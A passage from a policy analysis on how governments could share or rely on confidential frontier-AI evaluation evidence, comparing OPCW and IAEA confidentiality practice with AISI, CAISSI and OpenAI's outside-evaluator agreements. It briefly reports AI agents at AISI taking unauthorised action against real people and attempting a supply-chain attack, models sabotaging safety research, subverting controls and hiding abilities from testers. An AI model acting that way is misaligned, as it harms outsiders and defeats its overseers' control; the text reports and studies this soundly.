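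He writes two versions of the report on his findings. The full version goes to those directly involved, including the accused and any state that complained. Any member can ask for the second version, which omits the confidential material, and a summary goes into the annual report on confidentiality. Other governments can therefore learn that a leak happened, how serious it was and what should change, without learning what leaked. An AI arrangement could adopt this practice almost unchanged.

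Sanctions are strongest against individuals. Serving staff face disciplinary measures, while former staff can receive a written censure, lose a financial entitlement or be barred from working for the organisation again. After a serious breach that caused damage, the Director-General can waive the person's immunity so that a national court can try them.

A state at fault for a breach has to help resolve the matter and take legal action at home. The Director-General can also ask the Executive Council for "further action", which OPCW's policy doesn't define. The policy prescribes no fine or loss of access for a state that leaks, and it leaves compensation to separate, optional agreements. Under the OPCW Annex, the organisation isn't liable for breaches by its staff, so a chemical company whose process leaks through the Secretariat has no claim against the organisation. The company also needs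 its government to make the formal allegation.

If a state and the organisation disagree about a breach, the case can go to the Confidentiality Commission. Its 20 members, four from each of five regions, serve in a personal capacity. The Conference can also refer disputes to the Commission, and two states can bring one themselves. The Commission begins with mediation. If that fails, it reports on the facts and recommends what to do, but the parties don't have to comply. It can issue a binding award only in a dispute between two states, and only if both explicitly agree to arbitration beforehand, so a state that expects to lose can decline.

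Governments have taken steps to keep the Confidentiality Commission independent. The Permanent Court of Arbitration has been its registry under a 1998 agreement, so the Secretariat does not keep the files in disputes to which it may be a party. OPCW's list of members for 2023 to 2025 includes a Russian, a Ukrainian, an Iranian and a Briton, which suggests that governments on very bad terms can still agree on the Commission's membership.

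The Commission doesn't appear to have decided a real dispute. OPCW (2016) reported that nobody had called on it in the 19 years since its creation. Statements from its 2018 and 2024 meetings still describe it as ready "if called upon", and its members practise on invented cases. In the 2024 exercise, they rehearsed both conciliation and arbitration, with help from the Permanent Court of Arbitration for the first time.

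### How well the regime has worked

An absence of cases is weak evidence that secrets are safe. Serious leaks may be rare, but governments may also settle such matters quietly or see little use in a ruling the other side can ignore. Often a victim has nobody to accuse because it does not know which of many recipients was responsible for the leak.

Under OPCW's policy, the Director-General's annual report to the Conference should estimate how many confidential items the Secretariat received, produced, stored and passed on, and give the number of clearances, any losses, and any alleged breaches with the action taken. But the report covers the Secretariat's handling, and the policy does not require it to cover how many governments collect the declarations they are entitled to, or how well they store them. An outside state designing an AI arrangement would want to know both, because without the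 first, nobody can tell whether member states use their equal right to the data equally.

The regime has had at least one serious breach. In 2019 internal documents leaked from the OPCW's inquiry into a suspected chemical attack at Douma in Syria, and in February 2020 the organisation announced that investigators had found two former inspectors in breach of confidentiality. The leak concerned a disputed finding rather than a member's declaration, so it is weak evidence about whether declarations are safe. But any body that reaches confidential verdicts on AI models faces a similar risk, because people who believe a verdict is wrong and have no accepted way to say so may leak the file despite the threat of discipline.

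In April 2018 the Dutch authorities caught and expelled four Russian military intelligence officers who, they said, were trying to break into the organisation's Wi-Fi network from a parked car. Russia is a member and already had a right to every other member's declarations, so access to the shared data evidently doesn't remove the motive to steal information that isn't shared.

Nearly every country in the world has shared sensitive industrial data with rivals for decades, as the treaty requires, so it would be unfair to conclude that the system fails. This record suggests that governments will accept the risk of leaks for this type of data, but it doesn't show that they prevent leaks.

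### Testing the transfer on the AI evidence file

A chemical declaration mostly lists what is at a site and in what quantity. Someone who steals it may learn commercial or military secrets, but not how to make nerve agent. The comparison extends to AI only if a thief also couldn't learn how to make a biological weapon from the items in the invented biological test file.

The summary scores could go to every member state under a common label, since an early leak would mainly help a competitor, and the convention's system for sharing classified data was built to manage that sort of harm. The same applies to the number of hours the testers spent, the tools they used, whether the safeguards were on and how often people got past them.

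It is harder to decide whether to share the full list of test topics, because a novice could learn from it what a weapon maker has to get right, though not how. A list of general laboratory problems could probably go to everyone, but one that names the hard steps for a particular pathogen could not. The specific attack pathways behind the threshold are even more dangerous to share. They belong with the material that governments share in confidence, but they would have to stay within a much smaller group than the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

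The material to be withheld, from the answer keys to the unfiltered model, fails the test outright, and the chemical treaty offers no precedent for sending such material to every member state. Photographs of a site, process diagrams and data on reactions can stay locked up at the plant, where inspectors read them during a visit. The Annex requires the Secretariat to put inspection reports into less sensitive form, where necessary, before they go outside the Secretariat and the inspected state. Part C of the Annex also lets the inspected state protect sensitive items if it can still demonstrate compliance. Direct sharing therefore works for declarations partly because the most sensitive technical material is mostly handled separately or never leaves the plant.

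The risk of a leak rises quickly with the number of governments that hold a document. If *n* governments hold it and each has an independent chance *p* of losing it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose *p* is one in a thousand, which would be excellent security. With ten governments, the chance of a leak is about 1% in a year and 10% over ten years. With 193, it is about 18% in a year and 85% over ten. The value of *p* is invented, and the risks are not independent, since a competent thief will target the weakest holder. The ten-year risk matters more for a pathogen method than for a production figure, which is out of date after a few years.

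An AI version of the chemical regime's criteria would also have to put harm to people in general first. The existing criteria are based on how much a leak would damage the supplier or the treaty, and what advantage it would give the recipient. They cover harm to people in general only indirectly, through damage to the treaty's aims or to the citizens of a member state.

The recipients could also misuse the evidence. Working exploits for unpatched software, like those OpenAI said GPT-6 Cyber had helped to develop, would be directly useful to any government with a hacking unit. The duty to use shared information only for the treaty's purposes would forbid this, but it is hard to see how anyone would detect a violation. Such evidence shouldn't go to all members until the software is patched, and by then they would learn more about the model's past than about the current threat.

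The items that can be shared would tell an outside state much more about the model's score on the relevant questions than the published total does. In the invented file, the total shows only that this score was between 54% and 97%. Suppose the confidential declaration reported that 45 of the model's 136 correct answers were to irrelevant questions. The model must then have answered 91 of the 140 relevant ones correctly, or 65%. Leaking those figures would not help anyone build a weapon. But the state would be relying on the developer to have labelled the questions correctly. Chemical declarations have the same problem, and inspectors visit the plants to check them.

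### The duty to declare

These sharing rules only help if there is evidence to share. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to declare relevant chemical plants, so a government that wants to know about a foreign plant doesn't have to persuade the company that owns it. No treaty imposes a similar duty for frontier AI, and a confidentiality policy can't create one.

The duty would have to fall mainly on the United States and China, and an agreement without them would have few declarations to circulate. An AI agreement would also lack much of the reciprocity that helps hold the chemical regime together. A state that leaks a rival's chemical declaration knows that the rival has its declaration too and could leak it in return. Most members of an AI agreement would only receive declarations, so they would need another reason to keep the secrets, such as the threat of losing future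 access, a penalty the chemical rules do not provide for.

A developer state might sign if it wants other countries to patch systems or watch for outbreaks before a dangerous model spreads, or if it wants the same information about its main rival's models. The second reason is probably stronger, and it could lead the two powers to exchange information privately and leave everyone else out.

The timing of declarations and staff clearance would also have to change. Annual declarations suit chemical plants, which change slowly, but only 25 days passed between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and its verdict. Under the chemical rules, a Secretariat employee proposed for clearance on the day of the warning still could not have opened the file on the day of the verdict. An AI body would need to tell developer states about its staff in advance. It would also need a declaration whenever a model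 reaches a threshold, the developer can't rule out that it has, or someone finds a serious new way past its safeguards.

Even a short form would be useful. It could give the model's name, the threshold, whether the developer believes the model has crossed it or just can't rule that out, the scores by broad topic with their margins of error, how much effort the testers made, and the languages in which they tested the safeguards. None of this would help anyone build a weapon, and most of it could become public when the model went on sale. Someone would still have to examine the test itself to check the form.

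## Letting an international body see the data and report conclusions: nuclear safeguards

Nuclear safeguards are checks that show whether a country is diverting nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors and analysts from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) see a state's nuclear material accounts and visit its plants. Other governments mostly receive the agency's conclusions, whereas members of the Chemical Weapons Convention read one another's declarations. A similar system for AI could avoid giving answer keys and unfiltered models to nearly two hundred governments. But an outside state would have to trust conclusions about evidence it couldn't see, so it is important to know when governments have believed the IAEA and when they haven't.

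### What the agency may tell other states

Article VII.F of the IAEA's founding treaty, the Statute, bars staff from taking instructions from anyone outside the agency and from disclosing industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn at work. The IAEA circulated a reminder of this duty in 2021.

States that have promised not to build nuclear weapons sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, based on the model INFCIRC/153 (NPT Briefing Book, *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 2026). The agency may not pass on what it learns to any state, organisation or person. However, it may give specific information to its Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states, and to staff who need it, but only as far as its work requires. It may also publish summaries of the nuclear material it monitors if the Board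 and the states concerned agree. Under the agency's 1968 rules, the Board could publish summary lists without those states' agreement.

The inspected state has further protections. The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and the state can keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises for inspectors to read there. The state can also reject individual inspectors, although the Board may step in if repeated refusals impede inspections. The Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that most states have since adopted, gives inspectors wider access. It also requires the agency to keep strict secrecy rules on how staff handle information, their terms of employment and what happens after a breach. The Board must approve these rules and review them periodically.

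The Board may therefore learn more than the public, and the inspected state learns more about its own case than either of them. Under the Protocol, the agency must let that state explain a discrepancy before drawing any conclusion about it, and must tell the state the results within 30 days of establishing them.

The Board can report a state to the UN Security Council without proof of cheating if it finds that the agency is "not able to verify" that the state has diverted no nuclear material. It must first weigh how much assurance the inspections provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board. An AI body would need a similar power. Without it, the body would have had nothing to report in August 2026, when OpenAI said only that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra.

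### How the agency reaches a conclusion

The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) describes how the agency evaluates states with safeguards agreements. The agency has a separate evaluation group for each state, led by a country officer and made up of staff who understand that state's nuclear industry. The group compares the state's reports with the agency's own measurements, samples and camera footage, and with outside information such as satellite images, scientific papers, trade data and tips from other governments.

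The states supply most of the evidence. The agency receives about 700,000 accounting entries a year and checks them against one another, for instance by matching one country's reported export to another's import. If it finds a discrepancy, it first looks for ordinary errors, such as a mislabelled sample, and then raises the matter with the state.

The group writes a report, which its division reviews and a director clears. A departmental committee then examines it and recommends a conclusion to the Director General, who reports the findings on all states to the Board each year. The Board takes note of that report and then authorises publication of a short Safeguards Statement. The people who check an evaluation all work for the agency, mostly in the same department, and the official account of their work mentions no way for an analyst to record a disagreement.

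The agency draws a favourable conclusion when it has done the necessary work and found no sign of a problem. The value of that conclusion depends on how likely the inspectors were to detect a problem if there was one. For declared facilities, the agency's criteria set the chance of detecting a diversion at 90%, 50% or 20%, depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection. If a government puts the probability that a state has diverted material at *p*, and inspectors would detect the diversion with probability *d*, a clean result should lower the government's estimate to *p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *pd*). This assumes no false alarms. An initial estimate of 10% should fall to about 1% after a clean result from a check with a 90% chance of detection, and to about 8% if the chance was 20%.

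A report that testers "found no dangerous ability" in an AI model has the same weakness. Without an estimate of *d*, a government cannot tell how thoroughly the testers searched.

### What the published conclusion covers

In its Safeguards Statement, the IAEA words its conclusion for each group of states according to how much it could check. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020) groups the states as follows.

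| Group of states | Number | Conclusion for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation finished | 69 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, search for undeclared activity unfinished | 62 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement without the Protocol | 44 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
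| Agreements on specified items only (India, Israel, Pakistan) | 3 | The items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities |
| Recognised nuclear-weapon states | 5 | Material under safeguards in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities or left safeguards as the agreements allow |
| Parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty with no comprehensive agreement in force | 10 | None |

The agency also drew no conclusion for North Korea, where it had been unable to verify anything since 2009.

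For 2019 the agency concluded that Syria's declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. It also still thought it "very likely" that a building destroyed at Dair Alzour had been a reactor that Syria should have declared. Both statements can be true because the first covers only declared material, but someone who read only that one could overlook the limit and badly misjudge Syria's record.

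This grading developed over time. The agency's conclusion for 1997 covered only material and other items that states had declared and placed under safeguards (IAEA, 1998). The agency has since also become stricter about drawing conclusions from thin evidence. In 2019 Saudi Arabia was among the states with an old type of protocol for countries with little or no nuclear material. These protocols excused states from sending an initial inventory and suspended some of the agency's inspection rights, but Saudi Arabia still received the conclusion about declared material. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that the agency no longer draws any conclusion for the 13 states that still have such protocols. Saudi Arabia had given up its protocol by then.

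The Director General asked the Board to release only the first 21 pages of the 2019 report, which runs to more than 90. Those pages list the states in each group and describe the year's difficulties in general terms. The restricted part adds figures for each state on nuclear material, inspection work and late reports. It also contains many of the reasons for caution:

- Libya lost the conclusion about all nuclear material because inspectors could not verify the status of material it had previously declared at one location.
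- Inspectors did not carry out one planned activity at a research reactor in Sevastopol, in Crimea. The agency still concluded that all of Ukraine's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities.
- Three states kept inspectors out of parts of declared facilities. The agency had resolved one case by the end of the year and made progress on the others.
- In 21 accounting areas, measurements showed signs of bias or poor practice, and the discrepancies were statistically significant.
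- About a fifth of states restricted or significantly delayed the acceptance of inspectors.

The agency judged that none of this raised a proliferation concern. That may well be right, but the published wording for Ukraine is the same as for a state where every inspection went as planned. The discussion of access problems does not name the three states, even to the Board. An AI body could safely publish most caveats of this kind, such as that its testers never had access to the model without its filters.

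### The dispute over state-level safeguards, 2012–14

The agency had long inspected facilities according to standard criteria. Under its newer "state-level concept", it looks at a country's nuclear activities and abilities as a whole and adjusts its inspections to them. In September 2012 the General Conference of all members asked for a report on how this worked, which the Director General delivered on August 12, 2013 (GOV/2013/38). When the Board discussed the report that September, several governments raised questions and asked for more information. Russia, a prominent critic, objected in particular that the agency used information from national intelligence services and that the new approach left room to treat states differently on political grounds.

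The Secretariat invited written comments in November and held six technical meetings between January and July 2014. In its answer, GOV/2014/41, issued on August 13, it assured members that the agency would use only six factors to tailor its work, including the type of agreement and the state's technical capabilities. When analysts study how a state could obtain material for a bomb, they don't judge whether it intends to. The IAEA conceded that some intelligence from third parties had not been credible, though some had proved accurate. Analysts check such information against everything else they have, and always raise it first with the state concerned.

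The agency kept its inspection plan for each state internal, although it discusses relevant parts with that state. So the critics got a description of the method but could not check how the agency applied it to their neighbours.

The IAEA seems to have improved its method, as well as its explanation, in response to the argument. In 2019 the agency began a project to make its analyses more consistent, and in 2024 it finalised a revised internal procedure. Analysts now estimate how long a state would need to complete each possible path to weapons material, and sort the paths into two years or less, two to five years, and five years or more. Shorter paths and more sensitive materials get more checks. Specialists from 13 countries, including Russia and the United States, and from the European Commission helped set standard times for these estimates. The agency had applied the revised method to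 45 states by mid-2025. By its own assessment, the results are consistent and reproducible.

The full answer came almost two years after the first request, and describing the method revealed no state's secrets. An AI body should publish its method before its first contested verdict, when nobody yet knows which company or country the method will favour.

### The "alleged studies" documents on Iran

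In 2005 the United States gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) documents that appeared to describe Iranian work on uranium conversion, high explosives and a missile warhead. IAEA reports called this work the "alleged studies". Iran said the documents were fabricated and asked to see the originals.

The agency couldn't fully meet the request. In GOV/2008/15, of May 26, 2008, the Director General explained that the agency had much of the material only in electronic form and lacked permission to give Iran copies. It had been shown some of the other documents but not given them. This was originator control, and it conflicted with the principle that a state should have a chance to explain itself. Iran could deny a document it couldn't examine, but it could hardly show that the typeface was wrong or that a named official had worked elsewhere. In GOV/2009/55, of August 2009, the Director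 General complained that the suppliers' restrictions were making detailed discussions with Iran more difficult.

The agency set out its case more fully in an annex to GOV/2011/65, dated November 8, 2011. By then it had more than a thousand pages of the original documentation, information from more than ten member states, and the results of its own interviews and enquiries. It judged the information credible overall. The number of states offers limited reassurance, because allied intelligence services share material and several may have relied on the same source. The agency's own enquiries are better corroboration because its staff knew where the results came from.

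The final assessment, GOV/2015/68, followed on December 2, 2015. The agency concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and that some activities continued afterwards. It found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring certain skills, and it found no credible signs of the work after 2009. This conclusion is much more useful than a single sentence about peaceful activities because it gives dates, describes how far the work went and shows where the evidence stops, but it came ten years after the first documents.

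The same difficulty would arise if a government gave an AI body test questions based on classified data. A developer might learn that its model had crossed the threshold without being allowed to see the questions. The body could agree with each government beforehand on what it may show the developer, at least a summary detailed enough for the developer to respond to. If the government refuses, the body could still use the evidence to decide what to test next, but it shouldn't base a verdict on it.

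### UNSCOM and national intelligence gathering in Iraq

After the Gulf War, Security Council Resolution 687 of April 1991 created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to oversee the destruction of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Governments lent UNSCOM many of its inspectors, kept paying their salaries, and supplied aircraft, equipment and intelligence. With this support, the inspectors traced large imports of bacterial growth medium, and Iraq then admitted in 1995 that it had produced biological weapons agents.

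Because Iraq was hiding material, UNSCOM began to intercept the communications of the security units suspected of moving that material. UNSCOM relied on national intelligence agencies for equipment and analysis. The same units protected Saddam Hussein, so the intercepts were also valuable to a government that wanted to overthrow him.

In January 1999 *The Washington Post* and *The Boston Globe* reported that the United States had used the operation for its own intelligence gathering. Officials told *The New York Times* that American spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams. In March the *Post* added that American agencies had hidden eavesdropping equipment in UNSCOM's monitoring system without telling the commission. Richard Butler, who led UNSCOM, denied letting it serve any purpose except disarmament.

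The inspectors had already left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, so the spying reports did not end the inspections on their own. But they bore out what Iraq had alleged for years, and made it very hard to send the same organisation back. Resolution 1284 of December 1999 replaced UNSCOM with a commission whose staff were to be international civil servants. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but insisted that the commission give them none in return. UN weapons inspections did not resume until November 2002.

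An AI body would be at least as tempting to spies. Its staff might handle an unfiltered model, unpatched software flaws and a company's training methods, any of which a government could use the same day. It would help if the body paid its own staff and refused to give governments information in return for tips, although governments might then offer fewer tips. The body would also need to control its own equipment, since Butler couldn't police devices he didn't know about.

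### Leaks of restricted IAEA documents

GOV/2014/41 and the full 2019 report are marked for restricted distribution, but both are on the website Arms Control Law. The Director General's reports on Iran have often reached journalists within hours of going to the Board. Most of this material would be of little use to a bomb maker, but it lets outsiders see how the agency reasons, which caveats it dropped from the public statement and how it treated awkward cases. In that respect, the leaks have made the agency's conclusions easier to trust.

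American and British archives have partly made up for the International Atomic Energy Agency's lack of openness. McIntosh and Burr, in *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say*, found that researchers could read some documents there that the agency kept closed in Vienna. The agency had never published its 1996 transparency policy.

In September 2009, the Associated Press described a leaked internal paper in which agency staff judged that Iran had enough information to design and build a workable nuclear device. The Director General had not presented this assessment to the Board, and the agency responded that it had no concrete proof of an Iranian weapons programme. Analysts can reasonably differ over such evidence, but governments learned of this disagreement from a news agency, much as they learned of the dispute over Douma from leaked papers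 of the chemical weapons body.

Leaks also give inspected states a grievance. Tasnim's *IAEA Not to Disclose Confidential Information, Amano Says in Iran* reports that in 2015 Director General Yukiya Amano told Iranian lawmakers that the agency took confidentiality seriously and had a regime to protect it. IRNA (2021) reported that Iran's nuclear spokesman was still objecting to the amount of detail in the agency's reports, citing Article VII.F. A state that wants to limit inspections can make this complaint whether or not leaks are its real concern, so it is hard to measure how much the leaks themselves have reduced cooperation.

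More serious harm comes when the inspected state reads the inspectors' files. In May 2025 the Director General reported that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. A state that knows what the inspectors suspect can prepare its answers. Similarly, a developer that obtained an AI body's hidden test questions could train its model to fail them.

The IAEA keeps its safeguards network separate from its other computers, stores classified papers in safes and logs all activity on its systems. These measures mainly protect the raw data. The agency should write any report that goes to dozens of governments on the assumption that it will become public.

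### Confining weapon designs to weapon-state nationals

Some information was too dangerous to show most of the inspectors. Under Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) promise not to help other countries build nuclear weapons, and under Article II the other members promise not to seek or receive such help. Letting an inspector from Sweden or Brazil study a working bomb design might break both promises, and the inspector could take the knowledge home.

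In September 1991, IAEA inspectors in Baghdad found papers on Iraq's secret weapons programme. Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a car park for four days because they would not hand over what they had collected. The agency let only nationals of the nuclear-weapon states see weapon-design information, and those states' governments lent the agency specialists from their own programmes.

The International Atomic Energy Agency followed the same rule in South Africa. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk disclosed that the country had built and dismantled six nuclear devices. Specialists from weapon states joined the agency's team to examine the weapons side of the programme, while regular inspectors checked the highly enriched uranium against the production records. Other countries therefore didn't have to rely entirely on the specialists' word. If South Africa had kept a bomb, the uranium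 in it should have been missing from the accounts, which inspectors of many nationalities could read.

This precedent only partly suits AI. The Biological Weapons Convention gives no member a right to biological weapons, so no nationality obviously qualifies someone to read a biological answer key. It would make more sense to choose people who already know the subject, because a virologist who could have written the key would learn little from reading it.

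The specialists in Iraq and South Africa were also examining another country's programme. If only Americans could read an American company's most sensitive file, they would be judging a firm whose success matters to their own government. An outside state would therefore want at least a few readers from other countries. It would also want separate evidence, like the uranium accounts, that a less restricted group of staff could check.

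### When to believe a conclusion about the eight-item file

A government that can't see the evidence can still ask whether the body published its method, recorded dissent and relied on more than one source, where its staff come from, and how confident it is in its conclusions. Applying these questions to the invented biological test file shows what the body would have to do with each item and what it could safely tell outside states.

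| Item | What the body does | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and rationale of the threshold | Compares the wording with the confidential attack pathways | Whether the pathways support it, and who disagrees |
| Summary scores | Recalculates them from the raw answers | Confirmed or corrected scores, with margins of error |
| List of test topics | Looks for missing steps | How much of the relevant work the test covers |
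| Task texts and answer keys | Has specialists check the answers and relabel the questions | How many were wrong or irrelevant |
| Elicitation methods | Tries other techniques | How far the score rose |
| Transcripts | Reads a random sample that it picks itself | How often the answers would help a novice |
| Safeguard test results | Repeats the attacks and adds languages | Success rates for each language |
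| Model access | Runs a test that the developer has never seen | The result and the effort spent |

The first seven items mostly show whether the developer's declaration is correct. Running its own test on the model would also help the body judge whether the declaration is complete. The same difference separates a safeguards conclusion about "declared nuclear material" from one about "all nuclear material". If the body cannot run its own test, it should say only that it confirmed the developer's results.

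Suppose the developer has declared, as before, that the model answered 91 of 140 relevant questions correctly, or 65%. The body's specialists read the questions and decide that 40 of them would be useless to a weapon maker. The model got only 12 of those 40 right. On the other 100 it scored 79%, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The developer may have labelled the 40 questions as relevant in good faith, but including them made the model look considerably weaker. The body could publish the corrected figure without revealing any questions. It would also have to rescore the biologists on the same 100 questions before comparing them with the model.

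With a published method, governments could see how the specialists decide which questions count. The specialists should decide this before they see which questions the model got right, because otherwise they could pick questions to get the result they wanted. The method should also include an estimate of how often the testers would catch a dangerous ability if a model had one. The body could make this estimate by giving the testers models trained to hide an ability and counting how many they catch.

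Evidence from separate sources matters because repeating the developer's test can repeat its mistakes. The IAEA can use 26 qualified laboratories in 13 countries and the European Commission, including laboratories in China, Russia and the United States, and it regularly compares their performance. AI testing institutes in different countries could each write and run a hidden test on the same model. Agreement among their results would be weak evidence if they all took their questions from one company.

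The staff should come from both developer states and outside states, and the body should pay them rather than their governments doing so. Only a few need to read the answer keys. The others can check the scoring, the sampling and the safeguard tests, and object if the final report's conclusions go further than those checks support.

Finally, the body should publish its vote. Suppose all eleven reviewers agree that the corrected score is accurate. Nine find that the model has crossed the threshold, but two think written questions cannot show whether a novice would succeed in a laboratory. A government could restrict the model based on the majority's finding, or press for an uplift study with harmless materials to address the other two reviewers' concern.

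## Relying on AI testing institutes and private evaluators as intermediaries

No organisation inspects frontier AI models the way the IAEA inspects nuclear plants. An outside state that wants someone else to examine the evidence depends on government testing institutes, private evaluators given access by developers, or international scientific bodies. Intermediaries that see more of the evidence are generally less free to discuss it.

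### What AISI publishes and what it keeps for governments

AISI is part of the British government's science and technology department. It tests leading models before release, and its tasks include informing policymakers in the UK and "allied governments". Other states have to rely on what AISI publishes.

In April 2026 AISI reported on the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview. The model did somewhat better than its predecessors at "capture-the-flag" puzzles, which involve breaking into a vulnerable system to find hidden text, and significantly better at simulated multi-step attacks. Ministers soon warned business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that new models were becoming capable of work that used to require rare expertise. According to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026), AISI had found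 Mythos substantially more capable in cyber offence than any model it had tested before. A European government without access to Mythos could have used AISI's report to give its own businesses the same warning, but not to judge biological risk.

On December 1, 2026, AISI published a good deal about its "Zero Energy" test, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with help from the US security company SpecterOps, and deliberately planted no route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a model started with a connection to the network but no login credentials. AISI's only instruction was to obtain the scrambled form of an administrator's password.

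Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had rated Critical in September, succeeded in all 11 it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

AISI also listed the test's weaknesses. The models ran without their usual safeguards, and no security team responded to the attack. AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections that worked badly in the simulation. It had also misconfigured a router, which let the models reach internal systems earlier than intended. Knowing these weaknesses, an outside state can judge for itself how much the result proves.

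If the runs were independent and GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs. The model can therefore very probably break into this network at least three times in four. But all 12 runs attacked the same network, so they are weak evidence about any other. Zero Energy supports the claim that these models can work out attacks without guidance, but it can't show whether they meet OpenAI's definition of Critical, which covers many systems.

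A foreign cyber agency could act on the report without seeing the attack transcripts. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the test did not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, but he urged organisations to reassess their defences. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, his agency also advised them to take old systems offline and treat cyber risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as outdated. The main drawback for outside states is that AISI published the report three months after OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical.

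AISI added that the models' capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared in this blog". It probably meant abilities that the test did not measure, rather than that it had withheld its worst findings. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* supports this reading, as it quotes AISI calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling" and attributing this belief to the novel behaviour it observed. AISI had also predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, so outside states should trust its measurements more than its forecasts.

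AISI publishes much less about biology. Its blog posts from January to late October 2026 on particular companies' closed models deal with cyberattacks or misbehaviour, such as sabotaging safety research. Its biological posts from the same months cover open-weight protein models and whether coding agents can rebuild published biological tools. AISI reported chemical and biological tests of leading models as early as May 2024, so it presumably still runs them and keeps most of the results private. That may well be right, but a government trying to judge the invented biological test file would get almost no help from AISI's public work.

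Some of AISI's private advice has become public. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), briefed Burnham on November 29 about the growing risks. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that they concluded AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, although they were "highly uncertain". They also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

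AISI published the letter the next day because Burnham asked it to, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He could presumably have kept it private, and other governments can't tell how much similar advice he has withheld. The passages quoted in the press name no model or threshold. They give a foreign government AISI's general opinion, which is useful, but no way to check it.

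Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. AISI could teach them how to test a model, and several other national institutes already use its free testing software, Inspect. Sharing confidential results is harder, because companies might then stop cooperating.

Another government would also want to know how safely AISI handles dangerous models. During a cyber test in 2026, AI agents at AISI took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI itself disclosed the incident. It then described its security changes and the work that remained, and investigated why the model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack. The incident casts doubt on AISI's security at the time, but AISI's openness about it is a reason to believe its other reports.

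### The halt in publishing at CAISSI

The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a Commerce Department body until recently called CAISI. In July 2026 it was still working with AISI on a published assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. The two institutes found that the model trailed the leading American closed models in cyber ability. In August Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

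The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the centre, CAISI, was still not publishing its research, and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had also lacked a permanent leader for months. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months.

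The claim about informal reporting comes from two former officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about it. Some people told the Associated Press that closer contact with the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Others feared that the White House might alter or mute its findings to suit the industry.

For an outside state, the halt in publishing matters more than the reporting line. A reassuring report about an American model would be useful evidence if CAISSI published every result, but it is much weaker if officials publish only when it suits them. In that case, silence could mean that the model is safe, dangerous or untested. Informal reporting makes this worse because it may leave no document for a foreign government to request. If the White House treats the findings as national security information, originator control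 could stop even a willing CAISSI official from sharing them.

AISI has an advantage as an intermediary because Britain is not judging its own national champions. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI is well placed to be an honest broker because neither AI superpower created it. But they point out that it has no legal power to make companies share models. In September, Politico reported that the White House had asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. AISI regained access after 17 days.

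### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators access like that of employees. On November 16 the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. "Embedded" means that evaluators work inside the company. Most of the work concerns alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

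| Evaluator | What it examines | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them; six staff for four months | Selected models, including partly trained versions; training data; monitoring records; approved employees | Two reports, from which OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a type of training that rewards success | Versions of the model from that run, with training, test and monitoring records | Reports to follow |
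| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks | A handful of models, at least one of them internal only; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Its own report, after redactions, with no results on internal-only models |
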